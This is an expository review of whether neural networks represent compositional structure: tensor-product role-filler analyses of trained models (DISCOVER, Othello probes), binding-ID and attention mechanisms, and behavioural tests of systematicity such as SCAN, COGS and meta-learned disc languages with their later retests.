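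Much of this disagreement is about what to call classical. Guarini's test of implementation is more useful. A network implements a symbolic theory only if the theory gives a complete and precise account of how the network changes over time. A network comes close to meeting this test if it has independent roles, always unbinds them exactly and only exchanges or extracts parts, since a symbolic description then correctly predicts every structure it produces. A network with crowded or overlapping roles does not come close to meeting it. For example, if the network uses similar role vectors for neighbouring positions in a list, and unbinds each position with its own role vector, neighbouring items will contaminate one another more than distant ones. A symbolic description of the list gives the order of the items but does not predict this pattern of errors.

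## Role-filler structure inside trained networks

Smolensky developed tensor products as a way to design networks. In 1990 he doubted that the learning procedures of the time could teach a network to represent language, but he expected that if a network ever did learn this, explaining how would require an analysis like his. Language models have since learned to represent language, and researchers have begun to look for role-filler products in the hidden states they learn.

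### Sums of concepts and sums of pairs

According to the linear representation hypothesis, each concept has its own vector, and a hidden state is the sum of the vectors for the concepts present. If "dogs" is (2.0, −0.3) and "jump" is (0.6, 1.8), the hidden state for "dogs jump" is (2.6, 1.5). *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) cites studies that found such vectors for sentiment, toxicity and the refusal of requests.

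Simply adding word vectors gives "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" the same vector. One remedy is to treat each combination of a word and a position as a separate concept, with one vector for cats as subject and another for cats as object. But then the network needs a vector for every combination, and the two vectors for cats may have nothing in common, which was Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection to features such as +JOHN-SUBJECT.

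The rival hypothesis is that the network forms each combination from a filler vector f and a role vector r:

h = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + … + f_n ⊗ r_n) + b

Here h is the hidden state, W is a fixed set of weights that turns the grid of products into a vector the same size as h, and b is a constant vector. With 1,000 nouns and 10 roles, the equation needs only 1,010 vectors, along with W and b, instead of a separate vector for each of the 10,000 combinations.

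*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) argues that a claim about linear representations is well defined only for a particular model, location in the model, definition of the feature and set of test data. The same applies to claims about roles and fillers, so neither hypothesis can be tested until researchers specify these details. Both hypotheses also predict that the hidden state is a sum, so evidence that it is a sum of pairs does not show whether the network builds the pairs from shared parts.

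### Replacing a network's vectors with an equation

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, Thomas McCoy, Paul Soulos, Tal Linzen and Smolensky tested the role-filler hypothesis with a method called DISCOVER, which has four steps:

1. Record the vectors that a trained network produces for many inputs.
2. Choose a set of roles, and describe each input as a list of role-filler pairs.
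3. Adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the equation's results are as close as possible to the network's vectors.
4. Put the equation's vectors in place of the network's own, and measure how often the rest of the network still gives the correct output.

The first example was a recurrent network that reverses lists of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. One half of the network reads the list and compresses it into a single vector, and the other half produces the reversed list from that vector. The vector must therefore contain both the letters and their order.

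The researchers compared five sets of roles. In the list Q M Z C, for example, the role of M could be:

- second from the left
- third from the right
- both of these together
- between Q and Z
- simply present, the same role as every other letter

When each letter's role combined its positions from the left and from the right, the network wrote the correct answer from the equation's vectors at least 99.98% of the time in each of ten training runs. Positions from the right alone worked nearly as well. Positions from the left alone worked poorly, as one might expect for a network that starts its answer with the last letter. Giving every letter the same role also failed.

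McCoy and colleagues then extended the test to copying lists and to interleaving them (taking letters alternately from the start and the end), using four kinds of network, including transformers. With the combined positions, average accuracy was 97.3% for one of the twelve task-network pairs and above 99% for the other eleven.

These results can't be explained by the equation having enough adjustable numbers to fit anything. Describing each letter by its neighbours gives 729 possible roles, compared with 21 for the combined positions, but it did worse in every case. The networks also stored order mainly when the task required it. For sorting letters alphabetically, where the original order is irrelevant, treating the list as an unordered collection worked reasonably well.

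### Sentences read at the full stop

A language model computes a vector for every token at every layer, so it has no single vector for a sentence. McCoy and colleagues guessed that the vector for a full stop would summarise the sentence before it. They tested seven models, from GPT-2-XL to Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, by training a separate decoder to reconstruct the text from that vector alone. The decoder reconstructed all the simple sentences, such as "The spy helped the poet", without error. It usually reconstructed more than 85% of noun lists and more than half of a set of more complex sentences exactly.

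The decoder then received vectors computed from the fitted equation instead of the model's own. For the simple sentences, with subject, verb and object as roles, its accuracy was again perfect. For noun lists, with positions counted from both ends of the list as roles, it did about as well as with the model's own vectors.

The complex sentences included passives, relative clauses and clauses joined by "and", so a word's position no longer determined its grammatical role. Roles based on word order fitted much better than roles based on grammar. The task could have caused this, because the decoder had to write the words in order. The researchers so trained new decoders to write out the sentence's grammatical structure, but word order still gave the better fit. The code at the full stop is therefore closer to a numbered list of words than to a syntax tree, although other tokens may carry more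 grammatical information.

For complex sentences, the decoder often did better with the equation's vectors than with the real ones it had trained on. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, its accuracy was 96% with the equation's vectors and 71% with the real ones. McCoy and colleagues infer that the model's code has a symbolic structure that it implements imperfectly, and that the equation gives a clean version of that structure. The result shows that the decoder relies on something close to role-filler structure. But the equation may be removing useful information rather than flaws in the code, because a hidden state also has to help predict the next word. Information stored for that purpose would act as noise for a decoder that only reconstructs the sentence.

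### GPT-OSS on six tasks

The full-stop experiments show what a separate decoder can extract, but not what the language model itself uses. McCoy and colleagues therefore replaced GPT-OSS's own hidden states while it worked on six tasks:

- arithmetic, such as 7 + −6 × 3
- choosing which conclusion follows from two premises
- predicting the output of a short computer program
- turning active sentences into passive ones
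- changing past-tense sentences to the present
- turning statements into questions

They left the vectors for the prompt's instructions and worked examples unchanged, and replaced those for every later input token, at all 25 layers, with vectors produced by the equation. The model then had to answer from the replacements.

The roles that worked best were specific to the task, such as "adjective describing the object" or "second letter in the list called x". Each token's vector also had to include role-filler pairs for all the earlier tokens, with a role that combined the earlier token's position with the current token's. With these roles, the model's accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of normal, with the largest gap in arithmetic. Equations that stored only the current token in each vector did worse, so the hidden states must combine several pieces of information.

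GPT-OSS may not use exactly these roles. The experimenters chose them from their knowledge of each task, and a fit can succeed even if the roles include information that the model doesn't represent. For example, an equation whose roles give positions from both ends can fit a network that encodes only the position from the left, without using the position from the right. The inputs also came from templates or small artificial grammars, whose parts are fairly clear. Ordinary text has idioms, vague references and unfinished sentences, and nobody has specified roles for it in advance.

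### Editing one part of a structure

If a hidden state is a sum of role-filler pairs, an experimenter can replace one pair by subtracting its vector and adding another. To turn Q M Z into Q M U, McCoy and colleagues subtracted the equation's vector for Z in third position and added its vector for U in that position. Such an edit usually changes every number in the hidden state slightly. In the letter-list networks, these edits produced the intended answer almost every time.

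Across 31 kinds of edit in GPT-OSS, the average success rate was 90.3%. Some edits changed a filler. For example, replacing 3 with 8 in the input −2 + 3 × −4 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this kind worked 97.8% of the time. Other edits changed a role. Moving "polite" from the object to the subject made the model treat "The economists stopped the polite tourists" as if it were "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Moving adjectives this way succeeded in 98% of cases, compared with 96% for relative clauses and 89% for prepositional phrases.

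Editing only the affected word's vectors was nearly enough to replace a filler, but changing a role usually required editing the vectors of later words too. The model therefore spreads information about structure more widely than information about which words are present.

Since roles based on word order fitted almost as well as grammatical ones in the language tasks, the edits might only have been moving words along the string. McCoy and colleagues tested this with pairs of edits that make the same move in the string but different moves in the grammar:

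- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

Both edits move "popular" from fifth to eighth place, so the edit vector for one sentence would work equally well on the other if only word order mattered. Matching edits succeeded at least 94% of the time, and swapped edits at most 7% of the time when the sentences contained prepositional phrases. With relative clauses, however, swapped edits succeeded up to 61% of the time. GPT-OSS therefore uses grammatical structure in these tasks, though word order may account for part of the effect.

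The experiments answer one of Fodor and McLaughlin's objections to Smolensky, that the parts of a tensor product cannot be causes. Changing the vector for one part changes the model's answer as changing the part itself would. But a network with a separate, unrelated vector for every combination of word and role would respond to these edits the same way.

### Pairs left out of the fitting

To find out whether the combinations have shared parts, McCoy and colleagues fitted the equation to some of them and tested it on the ones they had left out. For example, they might fit it to lists in which C appears only in other positions and other letters come third, then test it on lists in which C comes third.

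If the network forms every combination of letter and position by the same rule, the equation can predict the vector for C in third position by multiplying a vector for C, learned from C in other positions, by a vector for third position, learned from other letters there. This doesn't work if the network has an arbitrary vector for each combination, because the other combinations then give no information about the missing one.

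The researchers compared the results with a generous estimate of what guessing could achieve. Suppose the list is A M C D Q W, and the equation was fitted without A, C and D in those positions. A guesser that knows all the letters and the places of M, Q and W still has to put three letters into three places. There are 3! = 6 ways to do that, so the chance of guessing correctly is 1/6. For n missing pairs, it is 1/n!.

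They also checked the test on two networks whose codes they had built themselves. One combined roles and fillers by tensor products, and the other assigned a random vector to each combination. DISCOVER fitted both codes well when no pairs were missing, which confirms that a good fit alone cannot distinguish them. It succeeded only on the tensor-product code when pairs were missing.

With several pairs missing, accuracy was well above chance for every letter-list network except the transformer that interleaved lists. The same was true for the full stops in all seven language models, except in the first layer of some, and for GPT-OSS on every task except arithmetic. Low accuracy does not prove that a code is unsystematic, because noise in the vectors could also cause it.

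The test depended on adding a penalty to the fitting procedure that pushes unneeded dimensions to zero. The penalty discourages fits that give each combination its own independent entry, which are possible with enough dimensions but can't predict missing pairs. The researchers set the penalty's strength using a separate group of missing pairs. On that group, it raised accuracy for Gemma's full stops from 0% to 86% with five pairs missing, where guessing would be right less than 1% of the time. For arithmetic, it raised accuracy from 8% to 43% with two pairs missing, still below the guessing rate of 50%. The penalty helps the equation find a shared structure, but it could not have produced correct predictions if the network's vectors had no such structure.

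This is the best evidence so far that trained networks do not represent cats-as-subject as an unanalysed label. However, the networks were trained without these gaps. Training on many combinations may have shaped their vectors into a regular pattern, and a network with such a pattern could still fail on a combination absent from its training data. Only behavioural tests can show whether it does.

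### Analogies and probes from the same equation

Zhang Enyan and McCoy, in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, showed that the equation predicts the results of several common methods for studying hidden states. The first is vector arithmetic. Take a network that reads lists of numbers, and compare its vectors for 2, 5, 7 and 2, 1, 7. Every pair except the second cancels out, which leaves:

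W((f₅ − f₁) ⊗ r_second)

The lists 3, 5, 0 and 3, 1, 0 differ in the same way as 2, 5, 7 and 2, 1, 7. If the vectors preserve this difference, subtracting the vector for 3, 1, 0 from the vector for 2, 1, 7 and adding the vector for 3, 5, 0 should give the vector for 2, 5, 7. In the trained networks, the correct list was nearest to the result 99.2% of the time, even with the three input lists allowed as answers. Word2vec analogies lose most of their accuracy when the input words are allowed as answers.

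The second method is linear probing, which trains a linear classifier to read a property, such as the subject of a sentence, from a hidden state. Zhang and McCoy built such classifiers from the equation instead of training them separately. They reversed W to recover the grid, applied the unbinding vector for the subject, and compared the result with the vector for each noun. Each step is linear, so the steps combine into an ordinary linear probe.

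To find the object, only the unbinding vector has to change, because the noun vectors are the same. The constructed probes were about as accurate as trained ones, and both did worse at the same list positions. The probes' success suggests that the subject and object codes use the same noun vectors. The analogies alone don't show this, because they would also hold if every pair had its own arbitrary vector.

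A sparse autoencoder's dictionary can hide this relation by listing "actor as subject" and "actor as object" as two features, with no indication that they share a part. Zhang and McCoy derived a dictionary from the equation, with one direction for each role-filler pair. On average, it reproduced 96% of the variation in six models' hidden states, compared with 98% for ordinary trained autoencoders.

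The equation itself accounted for less of the variation in the models' representations of sentences such as "the actor will see the chef." Its R², the proportion of variation it accounts for, was above 0.90 for three embedding models and above 0.60 for three language models, whose representations were read at the full stop. Zhang and McCoy suggest that the language models did worse because they had not been trained to represent sentences at the full stop.

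For language models, the equation may miss up to 40% of the variation in the hidden state. Every test sentence used the same template, so the three content words completely determined that state. Either the fit was imperfect, then, or the words affect one another's contributions. For example, "see" might add something different when a doctor sees a patient than when an actor sees a chef. Such effects would resemble Smolensky's suggestion that a network's representation of coffee varies with its context.

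### Squares and colours in a board game

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg looked for the same structure in a transformer trained on 20 million games of Othello. The network receives only lists of moves and predicts which moves are legal next, but its hidden states encode the state of the board. Earlier researchers had decoded the board from these hidden states using 192 directions, one for each pairing of one of the 64 squares with one of three labels (empty, current player's piece or opponent's piece).

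The three researchers treated the squares as roles and the labels as fillers. A probe with this structure read the board with about 99% accuracy, as did the separate directions, but it used only 57.5% as many parameters. When they edited the hidden state to change a piece, the network's predictions changed to match the new board almost without error.

The saving is less impressive than it looks, because only part of it comes from structure that the squares share. Only the differences between a square's three scores affect the answer, so two directions per square are enough, and this alone reduces the count to about 67%. Shared structure accounts only for the reduction beyond that. The vectors the probe learned for the squares are more persuasive evidence, because their arrangement reflects the board's rows and columns, which the researchers did not give to this version of the probe.

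### Binding by matching tags

DISCOVER describes the code a network learns but not how the network produces it. Transformers do not normally compute tensor products, and they can also use the separate vector they keep for each token. Some researchers have therefore studied how a model connects two tokens that belong together.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used short passages about where people live, such as one that places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They proposed that the model adds the same tag, called a binding ID, to the vectors for Alice and France, and a different one to those for Bob and Thailand. Under this proposal, the model answers a question about Bob by finding the country with Bob's tag.

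They estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over many passages, and used it to swap the tags on the two countries. The model, a version of LLaMA with 30 billion parameters, now placed Alice in Thailand and Bob in France. Its accuracy, judged against the original passage, fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping the tags on the names instead had the same effect, and swapping both restored the original answers. Using random vectors of the same kind made almost no difference. Changing the positions of the tokens also had little effect, so the tags are not simply a record of each word's position.

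Adding a tag works only because each token has its own vector. If the model added everything into one vector, the sum would contain Alice, Bob, France, Thailand and two copies of each tag, regardless of who lived where. Keeping track of those pairings in a single vector for the whole sentence requires an operation more like multiplication.

This affects how to interpret DISCOVER, because the tensor product equation can imitate an added tag when a vector holds only one pair. Appending a 1 to both f and r makes their grid of products include copies of f and r, and W can keep those and discard the rest. The single-vector letter-list networks and the full stops therefore give clearer evidence of multiplication than experiments in which the model can look back at each word. McCoy and colleagues also note that their equation includes holographic reduced representations and other major schemes of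 this kind as special cases, so a good fit does not identify which one a network uses.

Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model of the two families they tested, and binding IDs from one task worked in others. They also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different method instead of binding IDs.

### Positions, names and pointers

Later researchers linked the tags to order. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) found a small set of directions that encode whether an item came first, second or third, and showed that changing a vector along them changes which items the model treats as belonging together. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes this reliance on order, regardless of content, as a common finding. For example, the model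 identifies the box in question as the second one, then retrieves the second box's contents.

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) separates two steps, retrieving the position and retrieving the word. Swapping the order of two pairs leaves the right answer unchanged but shows which parts of the network retrieve the position. Swapping the answers within the pairs shows which parts retrieve the word. In the transformer studied, the second step was much more spread out than the first.

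Order turns out to be unreliable in longer texts. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In a simplified version of their design, one text states that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. A second text states that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. The researchers took the hidden state at the end of the second text, just before the model retrieved its answer, and put it into the first. The new answer depends on what that hidden state specifies:

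| Mechanism | What the hidden state specifies | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the second clause | jam |
| Lexical | the name Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to the word "pie" | pie |

The reflexive mechanism is needed because a transformer of this kind only passes information forwards. In "Tim loves tea", the vector for "Tim" cannot contain anything about "tea", which comes later. The model therefore cannot answer "Who loves tea?" by searching for a name marked with "tea". Instead, it needs a previously formed pointer to the name.

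With 20 clauses, position largely determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list, but explained only about 20% of the answers in the middle, where the other two mechanisms mattered more. A formula combining all three mechanisms had 95% agreement with the models' predicted probabilities. Answers that matched none of the three tended to come from clauses close to the position that the transferred hidden state specified. Similar role vectors for neighbouring positions would produce this pattern.

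Most of these experiments concern pairs. According to *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026), analyses of pairs miss the full structure when a text links people and attributes through several relations. The paper proposes that models represent structures with three or more elements using a code organised into cells.

### Attention as unbinding

Attention is a plausible way for a transformer to carry out such retrieval. For each token it computes a key, which other tokens can match, and a value, which they can retrieve. The token that needs information computes a query q. If attention used the dot products of the query and the keys directly, its output would be:

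(q · k₁)v₁ + … + (q · k_n)v_n

This is exactly the result of summing the tensor products v₁ ⊗ k₁ through v_n ⊗ k_n and taking the dot product of each row of the sum with q. The keys act as roles and the values as fillers, and the query unbinds them. Real transformers first convert the dot products of the keys with q into positive weights that sum to one, which strengthens the best match and suppresses the others.

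Dhayalkar (2026), in *Attention as Binding*, develops this comparison and argues that it should hold when the keys are nearly orthogonal and attention falls on only a few tokens. If the keys overlap or attention is diffuse, the output mixes several fillers, as unbinding does when roles are crowded. Dhayalkar suggests that this is why models confuse variables, but the paper's argument is conceptual, and it reports no experiments on trained models.

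A model may also fail to use a binding that can be decoded from its hidden state. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined cases in which models gave the wrong value for a variable mentioned much earlier in the text. In the final layer of Qwen2.5-3B, a linear probe could still recover the correct value in 74% of these cases, compared with about 2% by chance. Restating the value near the question raised the model's score from 0 to 399 out of 400 at one of the longer distances tested.

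## Whether trained networks behave systematically

A hidden state can contain the correct value of a variable even when the model gives the wrong answer, so a network's internal vectors are not enough to establish how it behaves. A network is behaviourally systematic if, whenever it can handle an input, it can also handle that input's structural variants. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from representational systematicity, which requires internal states with reusable parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 argument was about representations, but most tests of trained networks measure behaviour.

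Test performance doesn't always show whether a system has an ability. A child may know that a hidden toy still exists but not bother to look for it. Success can also mislead, and Vegner and colleagues give an example from animal research. Psychologists show an animal two identical shapes and reward it for choosing another identical pair over a mismatched one. Some took success as evidence that the animal understood sameness, until others found that certain animals were responding to the amount of variety in the display. A network can also pass a test by using a shortcut, and researchers can't rule that out without knowing what its training data contained.

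### Hadley's grades of systematicity

In 1994, Hadley proposed three grades of systematicity, which depend on how far the test sentences differ from the training sentences:

- A weakly systematic network can process new combinations of words, provided each word has already appeared in the same position. After training on "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim", it can process "Mary loves John".
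- A quasi-systematic network can also do this for sentences that contain other sentences, if each word has appeared in the same position in a simple sentence.
- A strongly systematic network can process words in positions they never occupied in training, including inside embedded sentences. If "John" has only ever been the person loved, it can still process "John loves Mary".

Hadley regarded the strong grade of systematicity as closest to what people do. Phillips reports in *Are feedforward and recurrent networks systematic?* that Hadley examined several well-known models, including those of Chalmers and Smolensky, and found that none had demonstrated this grade.

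### Copying numbers and following commands

In the late 1990s, the psychologist Gary Marcus trained networks to copy binary numbers, but the training examples were all even numbers, which end in 0. When later given 1111, a typical network produced 1110. People who see a few of these examples usually infer that the output is the same as the input.

Phillips explains that such failures occur because an output unit in a feedforward network learns only to stay off if its correct activation is always 0 in training. A recurrent network can avoid the problem by receiving and producing items one at a time through the same units. Phillips trained one to repeat pairs drawn from five items, one of which never came second during training. After 50 training pairs, the network correctly repeated 76% of the pairs with that item in second place, and after 200 it repeated all of them. Phillips still concluded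 that neither kind of network is systematic in general when each item has its own input and output unit.

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced a larger test, called SCAN, in 2018. It has 20,910 commands made from 13 words, and the network has to translate each one into a sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. Networks do very well on randomly chosen test commands, but this probably requires only weak systematicity. Vegner and colleagues note that even if training uses just 2% of the commands, each test command without "and" still appears about eight times on average within longer training commands.

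A harder division of the data, called "add jump", includes "jump" in training only as a command by itself. The network also learns commands such as "walk twice" and "look twice", and then has to carry out "jump twice". *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) describes another division, which includes "jump around left" and "walk right" in training but not "jump around right". Standard networks do badly on both. In *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026), two-layer transformers got none of the "add jump" test commands right under any training schedule tried.

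These scores are hard to interpret. Vegner and colleagues cite a 2018 paper which argued that simple modelling tricks can produce good results on SCAN without structured representations. Poor results can also stem partly from a test's format. In COGS, another test, networks translate English sentences into logical formulas. When researchers removed irrelevant symbols from the formulas and changed other details of the format without changing the meanings, the same networks did much better on new sentence structures.

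### Practising on thousands of small languages

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) asked whether a standard transformer would become systematic if it practised on many small languages. They called their method meta-learning for compositionality. Meta-learning means training a network on many tasks so that it can learn new ones from a few examples.

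Each language translates made-up words into rows of coloured discs. In the language they tested on people, four words stand for single colours. "Dax" is red, "wif" is green, "lug" is blue, and "zup" is a fourth colour. The other three words are functions, which Goodale and Mascarenhas call "thrice", "surround" and "after":

| Word | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| fep (thrice) | Repeats the colour before it three times | dax fep → red red red |
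| blicket (surround) | Puts the colour before it on both sides of the colour after it | wif blicket dax → green red green |
| kiki (after) | Swaps the strings on either side of it | dax kiki lug → blue red |

Functions can combine. In "wif blicket dax kiki lug", "blicket" first produces green red green, and "kiki" then moves blue to the front, giving blue green red green.

Twenty-five people studied 14 example translations from an invented language into rows of coloured discs, then translated 10 new instructions with the examples still on the screen. "Zup" appeared in the examples only by itself, like "jump" in SCAN. The participants had no practice with similar languages, but 80.7% of their answers were exactly right. With six colours available, a random guess at a row of two discs would be right one time in 36. When the answer was longer than any in the examples, they got 72.5% right. In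 about a quarter of their errors, they replaced each word with one disc, as if the function words were colours too.

The transformer was small, with about 1.4 million weights, and was trained on 100,000 episodes. For each episode, a program created a new language by assigning colours to four words and generating three function rules. Each function word came after its one argument or between its two arguments, and its rule arranged copies of these arguments in a row of two to eight parts. The program also generated 14 examples and 10 queries. The transformer received each query and all the examples as one string, and had to produce the right coloured discs.

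The network has to find the meaning of "dax" in the examples, because a word that means red in one episode may mean something else in the next. It is also trained to reproduce the answers to the examples, which teaches it to look them up. Its weights are fixed after training, so it can learn about a new language only from the examples in its input.

Lake and Baroni trained the network ten times from different starting weights and tested it on the language they had used with people, which they had kept out of training. The network's most probable answer was correct 92.9% of the time on average, and always correct in the best run. When they instead sampled answers from the best network's probabilities, 82.4% were correct, close to the human figure. This similarity is partly a result of the training, in which they had replaced some correct answers with typical human mistakes at about the human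 rate. A version trained only on correct answers averaged 93.6%.

They also adapted the method to SCAN and COGS by changing what the words meant from one episode to the next. The error rates were:

| Test | Standard transformer | With meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "add jump" | 99.27% | 0.22% |
| SCAN, "around right" | 51.13% | 0.04% |
| SCAN, "opposite right" | 100% | 0.06% |
| COGS, new words and word combinations | 6.08% | 0.87% |

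The same kind of transformer could therefore fail or succeed almost completely on "add jump", depending on how it was trained. But even with meta-learning, the error rate was 100% on SCAN commands that required longer outputs than those in training, and on three kinds of new sentence structure in COGS.

Lake and Baroni wrote that they had successfully addressed Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, but acknowledged that their method works only when a new episode resembles the training episodes. This limit affects how to grade the disc test on Hadley's scale. Within the test episode, "zup" has to take a position it has not occupied before, which is characteristic of strong systematicity. But in the training episodes, the same word had appeared in many positions with many meanings. The network had practised using a word it had met only by itself, whereas the people had to rely on abilities they already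 had.

### The retests of 2025 and 2026

In a June 2026 paper, Goodale and Mascarenhas retested the most systematic of the published networks. They kept the 14 examples from the human experiment and generated 100 new query strings with Lake and Baroni's program. They ran each string with every pairing of words and colours. The network got 51 of the strings right under every pairing, 24 under only some pairings, and 25 under none.

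One of the unreliable strings has the form "A surround Z after Z thrice", where Z is the colour whose word appears only by itself in the examples. "A surround Z" gives A Z A, "Z thrice" gives Z Z Z, and "after" puts the second part first, so the answer is Z Z Z A Z A. The network had succeeded on "Z surround Z after Z thrice", which has the same structure, but it gave the intended answer to this string only 46% of the time. Some of its other answers are defensible because they fit a different grouping of the words, and counting those as correct raises the figure to 70%.

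Accuracy also depended on details that should not matter. On the same string, it was 62% when Z was green and 16% when Z was yellow. Shuffling the order of the examples raised overall accuracy from 46% to 64%, but accuracy was still lowest for yellow.

Goodale and Mascarenhas next changed the number of repetitions in "thrice". The rules in training had produced rows of two to eight parts, and the network could learn to repeat a colour any number of times in that range, though less reliably for larger numbers. It could not learn to repeat a colour nine times, or to produce it just once, which means copying the colour, much like the rule that Marcus's networks had failed to learn. When they trained new networks without rules that produced rows of four, the networks could not reliably learn to repeat a colour four times, even though their training included shorter and longer rows.

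The failure at nine discs is partly due to the transformer ending its answers after eight. In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) trained their own copy of the transformer and gave it the first eight discs of longer answers. It ended the answer there with a probability of at least 0.98. They also found that it had an accuracy of 0% when it had to repeat a colour once, which a limit on length cannot explain.

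Lake and Baroni reported over 99% accuracy on 26 rules that were absent from training. But all 26 rules had eight parts, a length within the training range, and the queries applied them only to single colour words. Willkomm and colleagues similarly found accuracy above 93% for single rules of two to eight parts applied to single colours. The network can evidently learn an unfamiliar arrangement of discs from examples if the rule's length is familiar and its arguments are simple.

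The transformer has much more trouble with combinations. Willkomm and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 98.4% for two-word instructions to 64.5% for eight-word instructions, although the training instructions were up to eight words long. In some cases, the transformer applied each of two rules correctly on its own but failed when one had to operate on the result of the other. It also failed on rules of an unfamiliar form, such as those whose function word comes before its argument. More examples could also lower accuracy. A network trained with 15 examples per episode got 88% of new queries right when it received 25 examples, but only 41% when it received 40.

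The original test did not reveal these weaknesses because it was so similar to the training. The developers of the published network tested it on 200 languages, none of which had appeared as a whole in training. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) compared only the function rules, ignoring the particular words and colours, and found that 179 of the 200 languages used a set of rules that had already occurred together in training. The network's accuracy also varied widely between languages, falling to 41% on the worst one because the network treated a word for "twice" as if it meant "thrice". The only example with "twice" also contained "thrice", but the other examples made the meaning of "thrice" clear. Willkomm and colleagues tested five networks on this language, and all of them scored between 37% and 42%, so the error was not specific to one training run.

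The earlier result still holds after these retests. Ordinary training leaves a transformer unable to use "jump" in new commands, and meta-learning largely removes the problem. But the retests show that what the meta-trained network learned is narrower than a general ability to infer rules and combine them.

### Whether behaviour can answer the 1988 argument

Goodale and Mascarenhas argue that even a perfect score would not have met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, because test scores do not explain why minds in general are systematic. A perfect score would show only that a network can behave systematically, which Fodor and Pylyshyn had already accepted.

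The best answer to this starts with how systematic people actually are, because Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) inferred symbols from the way people think and speak. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, argue that people are imperfectly systematic and that networks show comparable abilities when researchers judge both by the same empirical standards. For example, knowledge of the world interferes with how both people and language models judge whether an argument is logically valid. If human thought only approximates a set of rules, a mechanism that approximates them may explain it better than one that follows them exactly. On this view, networks describe how minds solve the problems that logic and grammar define.

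Lake and Baroni's human data give this answer some support. They compared models by the probability each assigned to people's responses, including mistakes. The meta-learning network did much better than a symbolic model that combined the correct rules with random errors, but a symbolic model that included typical human mistakes did as well as the network. The network had a clear advantage only in a second experiment, in which 29 people guessed the meanings of instructions without seeing any examples. For that experiment, the network had trained on other participants' responses, while the symbolic model had only three general tendencies built in, such as giving different words different meanings.

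Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that human lapses do not show that the underlying ability is unsystematic. They add that the failures they found were in the network trained only on correct answers, which was supposed to represent the ability without the lapses.

This reply is fair, but it excuses people's errors on grounds that could also apply to networks. A network may also have an ability that something else prevents it from using, such as a tendency to stop after eight discs. Comparing the pattern of people's errors with that of networks would settle this. Goodale and Mascarenhas acknowledge that nobody has tested people on the 100 strings. They expect that people would easily learn to repeat something four times after practising with three and five, and it would be surprising if people did much worse with yellow than with green. If both expectations are right, human imperfection would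 not excuse these particular failures.

Lake and Baroni also suggest that people may acquire systematicity through incentive and practice. Children get better at learning words as they grow older, and mathematics and programming take years of education. A training process that reliably made networks systematic would partly explain why no minds have the gaps Fodor and Pylyshyn describe. However, Lake and Baroni accept that their procedure is not a realistic model of childhood. It also relies on languages generated by a systematic program, so it would not explain where systematicity first came from.

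Behaviour can still bear on the 1988 argument if researchers also examine the network's internal states. Vegner and colleagues point out that Fodor and Pylyshyn predict that any network that passes a test truly requiring systematicity must have systematic representations. A network that passed without them would refute the claim that such behaviour needs structured representations.

### Current language models

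In 2023, Lake and Baroni gave the disc task to GPT-4, which got 58% of the answers right when the examples were ordered from shortest to longest and 14% when they were in random order. Much stronger models have since replaced it, but the leading models of 2026 appear to have no published scores on either the disc task or SCAN.

In everyday use, language models do not show the gaps that worried Fodor and Pylyshyn. Griffiths and colleagues note that models can combine ideas that are unlikely to have occurred together in training, for example by writing a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many prime numbers. About 67% of the sentences produced by GPT-2, a much older model, had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training text. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that a gap remains between networks and people but is smaller than ever. Language models are hard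 to grade on Hadley's scale because outside researchers rarely know which words appeared in which positions in the training text.

The most recent assessment, *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026), is less favourable. They write that language models can do some tasks at a superhuman level but are still unreliable at solving unfamiliar problems by combining familiar ones. Some of the work they cite for this dates from 2022 and 2023, and they do not give an error rate for the leading models working unaided.

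Their own experiments used a smaller open model, Qwen3-30B. They trained it on short tasks, such as finding two items in a text of up to 64,000 tokens, and tested it on longer versions, such as finding eight items in up to 4 million tokens. The model by itself improved on the short tasks, but much less of that improvement carried over to the long ones than when it worked inside a harness, a program that manages what the model reads. The harness keeps the long text outside the model's input, and the model writes code that cuts the text into pieces, sends each piece to a fresh copy of the model, and combines the answers. After training on short tasks, this system could handle tasks 2 to 64 times as long. It also transferred what it had learned to other subjects, for example from sorting questions by type to identifying spam.

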